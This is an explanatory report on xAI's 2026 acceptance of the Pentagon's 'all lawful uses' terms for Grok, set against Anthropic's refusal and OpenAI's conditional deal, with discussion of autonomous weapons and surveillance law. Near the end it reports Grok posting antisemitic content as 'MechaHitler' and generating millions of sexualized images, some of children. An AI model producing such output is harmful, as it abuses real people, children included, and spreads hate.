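# xAI's agreement to the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" terms in 2026

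## The contracts and the demand for "all lawful uses", July 2025 to January 2026

In February 2026, news outlets reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to let the US Defense Department use its model Grok for any lawful purpose, including on classified networks. The agreement drew attention because xAI's rival Anthropic was refusing the same terms. The department later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and Anthropic was still fighting that finding in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

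xAI was two years old in the summer of 2025, when Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported its first large defense award; it merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2026. Anthropic makes the model Claude and also publishes research on AI safety. Grok and Claude are both large language models: programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, answer in ordinary language and, given access to other software, carry out tasks.

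### Four contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department may spend up to $200 million under each award. OpenAI had already received its contract on 17 June, and the other three received theirs in July, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. The stated aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that works through a chain of steps with little prompting.

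The announcement gave almost no other detail, but a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced over 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to exchange information with the department, which could give them test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would report on how their models performed, comment on the department's strategy and forecast the risks of coming models. Their engineers and policy staff would join military personnel in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as a game.

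So xAI and Anthropic started from similar positions, and both were selling the military more than a subscription. The released papers leave unclear how much of this work each company did, since a contract records only what the parties promised.

It is also unclear how xAI came to be one of the four. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025), quoted a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's award "came out of nowhere", although the department had spent months considering the company's competitors. A second page from her office, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, cites reports that nobody had considered xAI for such a contract before March 2025. Both accounts come through a critic of the award, and they can't be checked against the official announcement because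 it doesn't describe the selection process. They are plausible and consistent with the award dates, but they do not establish favoritism. Warren only asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked in the government.

### The classified side

The Defense Department classifies its computer systems by the sensitivity of their data. Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified material, and Levels 6 and 7 cover classified information (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A model on an unclassified network might summarize regulations or draft a training plan, but on a classified network it can work with intelligence reports and operational plans, so a supplier's restrictions matter far more there.

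Claude had a head start in classified work, mostly for procedural reasons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, lists these reasons among the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. These included the Maven Smart System, the military's software for intelligence and targeting. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company (one whose models are among the most capable) on the government's classified networks.

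Other companies also had approvals for classified work. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* noted in July 2025 that Microsoft's service built on OpenAI's models already had approval for the highest classification level, and that Google's cloud had reached Impact Level 6. But Claude was actually in use on a classified network, which goes further than approval, so the alternatives were somewhat behind if the department wanted to replace it.

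Anthropic's usage policy for Claude Gov, its rules on what customers may do with the model, was already looser than the commercial version. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for instance, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as "a purely contractual limit", meaning that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department used the model.

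### The January directive

The department objected to such policies before 2026. In fall 2025, it was discussing with Anthropic whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform for AI models. It told the company to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then turned the demand into a general rule. On 9 January 2026 he signed an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department (Department of War, 2026). Most of its six pages concern speed. New models should reach the troops within 30 days of public release, and the department should accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (models that do not reliably behave as people intend). In the single paragraph on usage policies,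 near the end, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services.

Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, points out that this wording can apply to the models as well as to contracts. A model trained to refuse certain requests also limits lawful military applications, whatever the contract permits. On that reading, a supplier could sign the clause and still not meet Hegseth's demand.

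Hegseth gave the speech three days later, as Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) confirms. He spoke at Starbase, SpaceX's launch site, after Musk introduced him. IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* reported that he promised "the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network" and named Grok and Google's Gemini as the models that would arrive that month. He also said he was shrugging off models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) noted that he went ahead despite a worldwide backlash over sexualized images that people had made with Grok. Hegseth announced Grok for classified networks weeks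 before anyone reported that xAI had accepted the terms for them.

### What the phrase permits

Law, Pentagon policy and contract terms can each limit how an officer uses an AI model. Law comes from the Constitution, Congress and treaties, and the Pentagon cannot change it. Pentagon policy consists of directives and manuals that bind people in the chain of command, but the Pentagon can rewrite them. Contract terms bind the two parties that signed them, and ordinarily neither can change them alone.

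A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" gives up its contract terms as a separate limit on use and relies on law and policy instead. In practice it relies mainly on law, because the department can change its policy. Hegseth's January memorandum set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute, and it ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new strategy. It is unclear from the phrase alone whether a use that breaks a department directive, but no statute, counts as lawful, though this matters less than one might expect because the department can change the directive first.

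Tillipman argues that the government is the first interpreter of what is lawful and, at the moment of use, often the only one. A contractor that disagrees can go through a disputes process, but this may take months or years, and the usual remedy is money. Anthropic's July 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible instrument outside the main federal contracting rules. These agreements include a disputes process only if the parties write one in.

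The same reasoning somewhat weakens Anthropic's position. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model will struggle to enforce a ban, and Tillipman also thinks contracts are a poor way to govern surveillance or weapons. But a written prohibition still gives the department's lawyers a reason to say no, and it gives the supplier grounds to object if a breach comes to light.

The department replied that the ban on surveillance was redundant. Its chief technology officer maintained that law and Pentagon policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans, according to a Just Security analysis reproduced in beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* argues instead that if the department insists on "any lawful purpose" over a ban on mass domestic surveillance, it must think that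 such surveillance is sometimes legal. That does not strictly follow, because an official could object on principle to any supplier's veto, even over things the military never intends to do. Whether the ban was redundant depends on what the law and the policies forbid, which differs between weapons and surveillance.

### A drone that picks its own targets

A drone that uses an AI model to find and attack targets with no further human decision after launch is a fully autonomous weapon under the definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists quoted that definition at the time.

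Under the law of war, the drone's users, like those of any weapon, must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. There is no international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, or even an agreed international definition of them, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. In mid-2026, committees in Congress were working on rules for such weapons, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called their path to passage uncertain. So if the drone can meet the law-of-war tests, its autonomy alone does not make it unlawful.

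Department of Defense policy adds further limits, set out in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve each shot, though people often think it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Army Recognition, *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive*), but the department decides what is "appropriate". The main procedural hurdle, according to a Department of Defense summary, is that senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and deployment, unless it fits specific exemptions. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator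 Ruben Gallego (2026) writes that the directive also requires a weapon to work as intended, operate within a defined area, allow its operators to stop it and withstand an enemy's attempts to manipulate it.

Those are serious requirements, and our drone might well fail them. But they can change without Congress or any supplier having a say. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. This prompted Gallego to write, because he feared that a rushed rewrite would weaken testing and raise the risk of friendly fire. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

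Anthropic's contract terms barred the department from using Claude in the drone even after the senior officials had approved it, whereas under "all lawful uses" their approval would be enough.

A language model is more likely to help choose targets from a command post than to steer a drone. If the software proposes targets and a person approves each strike, the weapon is not fully autonomous, and Anthropic's ban might not apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should expand to treat target-selection software as itself a weapon system.

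### A search through purchased data

Suppose a defense intelligence analyst has phone-location records, bought from a data broker, that cover everyone in an American city. The analyst asks a model to find the people who attended a protest, work out where they live and list who they meet.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's phone-location history from a phone company. In that case the government had compelled the company to hand over the records. Here a broker sold them willingly, and agencies have treated purchases as falling outside the rule. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires court orders for certain kinds of electronic surveillance, such as wiretapping inside the United States for intelligence purposes. It is mainly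 about how the government intercepts or obtains communications, so it has little purchase on a file that was for sale. (It also permits some collection aimed at foreigners abroad that picks up Americans' messages without a warrant, which the Just Security analysis says the government does not count as mass domestic surveillance.)

The 1981 Executive Order 12333 sets the main rules for collection by intelligence agencies. The analyst would need an authorized intelligence purpose and would have to follow procedures approved by the attorney general for information about Americans. A search aimed at people merely because they protested should fail these requirements. But the order allows agencies to collect publicly available information, and the department's 2016 manual for applying it includes information that the public can buy in that category. The order has legal force but, unlike a statute,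 can be amended by a president alone. The June 2026 White House memorandum bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which adds little protection against a search that the government considers authorized and lawful.

AI reduces the labor that surveillance requires. Buying records on a million people used to be of limited use because somebody had to read them. CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* observes that the scarcity of analysts and linguists forced agencies to set priorities. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a capable model could shift the practical limits of surveillance even if the government obtained every dataset legally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made nearly the same argument to the department in the emails that the court later reviewed. He wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not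 written to address".

The department's claim that a contractual ban would be redundant is therefore harder to defend for surveillance than for the drone. A contractual ban on mass surveillance of Americans could forbid a search that the law, as the government reads it, allows. The ban's effect would still depend heavily on the definition of surveillance, since a department that does not regard the analysis of purchased data as surveillance could sign the ban and run the search anyway. With "all lawful uses" in the contract, the department would not need to argue over that definition with its supplier.

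## xAI accepts and Anthropic refuses, February and March 2026

### The reports about xAI

Unnamed officials first disclosed that xAI had accepted the terms. On 19 February Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quoted a senior administration official as saying that one of three companies negotiating over classified work was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level". A second source identified the company as xAI; the other two were Google and OpenAI. On 23 February the New York Times reported that xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems, and a defense official confirmed the deal, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*. xAI did not answer requests for comment on either occasion.

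Officials had a reason to publicize the deal, since it put pressure on the companies that had not signed. But two of them soon made the same claim under their own names. Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary of state who had worked for Musk's government efficiency initiative, wrote on X at the end of February that Musk and xAI had already accepted "all lawful uses". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post story, reported that he took this to mean Musk had "agreed not to shut off U.S. systems for nonlegal prudential discretionary reasons". That promise goes further than giving up restrictions on use, because a supplier could permit every lawful use and still keep the right to end the contract. It is unclear whether xAI gave up that right.

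Lewin works at the State Department and may have been passing on what he had heard. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, is a better source because he led the negotiations with Anthropic. In a podcast aired on 6 March, he said xAI, Google and OpenAI had all agreed to the Pentagon's terms, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

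Musk posted on X that "Anthropic hates Western civilization". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he and other allies of President Trump had pledged not to question Pentagon policies, but it quoted no such pledge from Musk. Neither he nor xAI responded to the newspaper's questions, and neither appears to have publicly described what xAI agreed to.

The military did not start using Grok on classified systems as soon as xAI signed the agreement. A senior Pentagon official relayed xAI's assurance that Grok was ready for classified settings, according to *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company’s AI tech*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer about events on 24 February. But on 7 March, *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) still listed xAI among the companies whose models the military was not yet using on classified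 systems.

### Grok as a replacement for Claude

Defense officials admitted that they depended on Claude and that replacing it would be very difficult. "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them", one said before Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

Grok itself was part of the difficulty. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems* quoted a New York Times sentence that xAI's model "is not considered as advanced or as reliable as Anthropic's". The sentence does not identify who held this opinion. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* attributed it to officials and added that the Pentagon considered OpenAI's and Google's models on a par with Claude. None of these reports cited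 test results.

The other part was that Anthropic had done more to fit its product into the department's work. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported that Michael called the company "deeply embedded" and said its competitors had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work alongside military customers. A better model would not have solved that problem quickly.

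The department was also pressing Google and OpenAI. The New York Times reported on 23 February that Google was "close" to a classified deal and OpenAI was "not close". A defense official disputed this, telling Axios that talks with both companies were continuing and that both would have to accept "all lawful purposes". OpenAI signed four days later. In March, Michael was still trying to bring Google's models into classified settings.

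### The drone contest

Together with SpaceX, xAI had also entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software for directing drone swarms by voice. The contest opened in January and was to run for six months in five phases, from software development to real-world tests, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Later phases include finding and attacking targets. SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on the entire project, although Musk had signed an open letter in 2015 warning about autonomous weapons.

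OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also bid in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, although Axios called xAI the only bidder among the frontier labs. The same Axios report described a limited bid by OpenAI, which offered to translate voice commands into digital instructions and ruled out drone control, weapon integration and target selection. Axios may have meant that only xAI had bid for the whole job, but later reports cast doubt on that. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) revealed that Anthropic had submitted a proposal during its dispute with the department. Google had also bid but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

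All four companies took part in some form, so the contest separates xAI from its rivals less than the first report suggested. xAI's bid shows that it was willing to work on weapons, but not what its contract for Grok permits. Anthropic's bid does not necessarily contradict its position. Its exception covered weapons that select and attack targets without a human, and a swarm under a person's spoken command might fall outside it, depending on whether the person or the swarm picks the targets.

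### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Relations between the department and Anthropic had worsened since early January, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military used Claude in the raid through Palantir, a data analytics company, and Anthropic later asked Palantir about Claude's role. Michael told the podcast that he had then worried that a guardrail or model refusal might stop the software during the next operation, and that the department had no alternative supplier. Anthropic has called the inquiry routine, Ma reported. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Amodei told the department Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation at issue.

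Hegseth and five senior officials met Amodei at the Pentagon on 24 February. One source told Axios that the meeting was "not warm and fuzzy at all", and another called it cordial. The best account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was there and whose description the government did not dispute in court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

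Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". The court put the deadline at 5:00 p.m., while Metz and others reported 5:01 p.m. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other federal agency.

Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. A senior defense official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards. It was unclear whether the law allowed this. One defense consultant suggested that Anthropic could argue in court that it supplied custom software rather than the commercially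 available products the law covers.

### Anthropic's refusal and the department's position

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he defended Anthropic's two exceptions on different grounds.

He objected to mass domestic surveillance in principle, even where it is legal, and repeated the argument from his emails to the department that the law had not caught up with AI. His example was the purchase of Americans' movement and web-browsing records. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

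His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He accepted partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he argued that current models were not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary oversight did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make such systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. Better models could eventually remove much of this objection, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

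Amodei also argued that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The threats are not quite incompatible, since a department can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and Michael's account of the weeks after the Maduro raid describes roughly that. But the supply-chain law Hegseth later used concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, which is much more serious than a supplier being difficult. Hegseth had raised no such risk at the meeting.

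Earlier on 26 February, before Amodei published his refusal, the department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. He said it only wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. Hegseth had already told Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions.

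Michael later gave a more practical reason. Each time he put a scenario to Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile or a drone swarm, the company offered an exception to its ban. He said this couldn't work because he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. A defense official claimed that when Michael asked about shooting down a nuclear missile, Amodei replied that the military could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

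Michael's remarks are hard to reconcile with Parnell's denial. He said he needed a partner to work with him on autonomous systems "because someday it'll be real", and he complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people". A person familiar with the talks told the Washington Post that Michael was on the phone just as Hegseth announced the designation, suggesting that Anthropic allow analysis of some bulk data on Americans. Parnell may have been sincere if the department does not count such analysis as mass surveillance. Even so, the two sides were arguing about something the department wanted to be able to do, not only about who should set the rules.

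### The order and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies such as the Defense Department would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Metz pointed out that, taken literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, which are defense contractors and major investors in Anthropic.

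Michael set out the reasons for the designation afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable its model or change how the model behaved during military operations, and he cited the company's insistence on terms stricter than the law and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Anthropic received two letters, each based on a different statute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic challenged them in two separate cases.

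Negotiations had not quite ended. On 2 March, Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." When Amodei said publicly that discussions were continuing, Michael replied that there were no active negotiations.

The letters were much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation restricted customers only when they used Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. The government's lawyers later conceded in court that contractors would not lose their defense work for using Anthropic's products elsewhere.

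The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all of the department's systems and networks within 180 days, or by about the start of September. The order, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates to 5 March, also extended the ban to contracts with the defense industry.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, started talks with the department on 25 February and announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's deadline. He had urged the department not to designate Anthropic. Unlike xAI, OpenAI published part of its contract, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

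The contract permits "all lawful purposes", yet OpenAI says it maintains three red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The contract's wording is weaker than that list. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot. Altman's public commitment to "human responsibility for the use of force" was also close to existing Pentagon policy and fell short of Anthropic's ban, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted.

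OpenAI relies on technical control for much of the rest. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. It operates its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that detect prohibited uses), and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the department. OpenAI also says that the contract holds the department to today's surveillance and weapons rules even if they later change. This is hard to confirm because the published extract specifies the version of only one document, the 2023 weapons directive.

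On 2 March, the day of Michael's memorandum against Anthropic, OpenAI and the department added a clause to their deal restricting domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased personal data. The clause comes close to what Anthropic had wanted, but it covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. Legal experts told Metz that the department could still analyze data about Americans that it had picked up inadvertently while monitoring foreigners. Lewin had described OpenAI's deal as a compromise that Anthropic had rejected, but he was writing before this amendment.

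OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, and Michael said he wanted to give all of them "the same exact terms". If he meant OpenAI's amended terms, xAI might have gained a surveillance clause that it is not known to have requested. If he meant only "all lawful uses", xAI's contract may not contain that clause. Public information in early March did not show which he meant.

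On paper, OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had, while Anthropic insisted on firmer contractual bans. Anthropic trained Claude to behave safely, but the monitoring in Claude's government version could not block requests, and Anthropic could not see the results. The table compares the three companies' positions in early March 2026.

| | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard accepted** | "All lawful uses", including classified work, according to officials | All lawful uses except two; refused the department's unqualified standard | "All lawful purposes", with conditions |
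| **Stated exceptions** | None known | Mass domestic surveillance of Americans; fully autonomous weapons | Intentional domestic surveillance; directing autonomous weapons, or making other high-stakes decisions, where existing rules require a human |
| **Technical safeguards kept** | Unknown for classified work; Axios reported that xAI had lifted its ordinary safeguards for unclassified work | Safety training; limited monitoring that could not block requests | Cloud-only use; safety software under OpenAI's control; cleared staff |
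| **What was public** | Officials' statements, but no contract text or company account of the terms | Amodei's statements on the dispute | Contract extracts and a company explanation |

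## The arguments over xAI's choice and over Grok

xAI does not appear to have publicly defended its acceptance of "all lawful uses", so the case for it comes mostly from the officials who wanted it. Critics, for their part, wrote more about Anthropic's refusal than about xAI's consent, though most of their arguments carry over. They also had complaints about Grok itself that would stand whatever the contract permitted.

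### Who should set the limits

Defense officials argued mainly that the military, not Silicon Valley executives, should decide how to use its tools. Axios reported that they also thought arguing with a supplier over individual uses was unworkable. Michael was blunter, writing on X that Amodei "wants nothing more than to try to personally control the US Military", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

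But a supplier that refuses certain terms does not control the military, which can buy elsewhere. Warren (2026) pointed out to Hegseth in a letter on 23 March that he could have ended Anthropic's contract or kept Claude on unclassified systems only. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, adds that the administration had accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025. In a letter included in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026), defense and technology leaders from both parties also objected to the threatened designation. This reply seems right, but it supports xAI's choice as much as Anthropic's, since a company that may refuse the terms may also accept them.

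In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy, a technology policy fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts part of the department's premise, that a company's terms of service should not set the legal boundaries for AI in war. She wants Congress to set them, but Congress had done little by the deadline. Four senators with senior roles on defense, from both parties, asked the two sides to keep talking. Two Democrats, Edward Markey and Chris Van Hollen, urged Hegseth to negotiate in good faith with all his AI contractors, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

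### Whether the law is enough

If the law already forbids the abuses that worried Anthropic, as Michael maintained, then xAI gave up nothing of value. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, partly agrees. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, that large-scale AI analysis of Americans' personal data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment. He also doubts that autonomous weapons can distinguish military targets from civilians well enough to comply with the law of war. But he concedes that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has directly addressed such surveillance.

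Duffy, a guest on the same podcast, thought agencies could lawfully buy and combine a great deal of personal data. xAI's terms permit that kind of search if Duffy is right, but not if Toh is. The public might never learn which reading the department's lawyers had adopted for a classified network.

Duffy thought the concern about domestic surveillance applied more to the National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI than to the Defense Department, because such surveillance falls outside the department's traditional work. Toh answered that the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and that nobody outside knows how much the two share.

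Congress recently required the department to tell lawmakers when it waives its own safeguards on autonomous weapons, and why. Toh called this requirement, which doesn't prevent waivers, "the bare minimum".

### Reliability and testing

Amodei's doubts about reliability apply to any current language model. An Axios source said the companies do not fully understand how their models will respond in some situations, or why, and asked whether a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behavior might be too catastrophic to accept. Axios gave the example of a weapon that can shoot down a drone swarm almost instantly but might also fire on a civilian flight.

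There is no sign that xAI has solved this problem. Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) that he did not believe Grok and Claude were "peers in performance right now" on everything that matters to the department. So if unreliability is a reason to keep Claude out of lethal decisions, it is at least as good a reason to keep Grok out.

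The department can reply that military testing should determine whether a model is used in a weapon. Even under a permissive contract, its directive requires testing and review before a model goes into a weapon. The department can also use tests to approve a model for one weapon and reject it for another, whereas Anthropic's ban covered every fully autonomous weapon.

That is a good argument if the tests happen and can detect the failures that matter. Testers would need about a million realistic trials to expect to see a one-in-a-million failure once, and an enemy will try to create conditions the testers did not think of. Hegseth's January memorandum emphasizes speed, which does not suggest much patience for such extensive testing.

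### Checking a promise on a classified network

Axios' sources disagreed about whether Anthropic could tell how the military used Claude. One doubted that the company could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use. Another said that Anthropic had visibility into how Claude was used and was confident that the department followed the company's policies. The later court record supports the first source's account, since it treats Anthropic as unable to see directly what the department did with Claude Gov.

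Duffy also raised with Hendrix the possibility that a model might run inside the products of data brokers or license-plate-reader companies, so its maker could contribute to mass surveillance without any agency using the model directly. A supplier that discovers a breach has few remedies. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract, but Duffy observes that Anthropic also assumed it was free to leave, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

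A defender of xAI could conclude that it gave up only a promise it had no means to enforce. But "all lawful uses" has the same problem, because an outsider who cannot check whether the Pentagon keeps to a contract cannot check whether it keeps to the law either. One of Axios' sources thought "the whole game" was to build technical safeguards and then oversee how the military had used the model. OpenAI kept some of that control, but nobody has shown publicly whether xAI did.

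### Did xAI weaken the other companies?

On 6 July Warren (2026) accused the department of using its deals with eight other suppliers, including SpaceX, to press Anthropic into dropping its limits. The department had announced those deals on 1 May. The accusation also fits the department's conduct in February, when officials publicized xAI's acceptance while still negotiating with its rivals.

The effect on those rivals is harder to find. xAI's agreement did not stop OpenAI from getting technical safeguards and a clause on surveillance, and it did not give the department a ready substitute for Claude. OpenAI's agreement probably hurt Anthropic more than xAI's did, because officials reportedly thought better of OpenAI's models than of Grok.

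Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Amodei, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman told his staff he was seeking the same guardrails as Anthropic. The government had leverage that did not depend on xAI. In an interview with The Information, published as *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative AI companies. xAI's acceptance probably helped officials present their demand as normal, but there is little evidence that it changed the terms other companies could get.

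### Grok's public failures

In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". It still appeared to be using the name on the afternoon of 14 July, the day the Pentagon announced xAI's award, according to Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at ‘Grok for Government’*.

The sexualized images followed in early 2026. In a letter to Hegseth on 15 March, Warren (2026) cited researchers' estimate that Grok had produced more than three million of them, including over 23,000 of children. State attorneys general and US allies opened investigations. Musk has said he is committed to preventing child exploitation, and in January he announced xAI would limit its image tools to paying customers. Warren also cited a BBC report that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google's search results.

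How much these failures matter to an officer who wants a summary of an intelligence report is unclear. A government version can run with different settings, and a classified network should not expose its users' conversations to a public search engine. The failures are better evidence about xAI than about how Grok would perform any particular military task. They suggest that the company released products without finding, or without fixing, serious faults.

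### Warnings inside the government

Federal officials had more specific worries, which The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 February, four days after news of the classified deal. Most of its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter.

In a classified review of language models in November 2024, the NSA found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude. These concerns discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The department's AI office also declined to pursue Grok during the Biden administration. Officials there had trouble tracing the sources of its training data, considered its guardrails weak, and thought xAI did too little red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its flaws).

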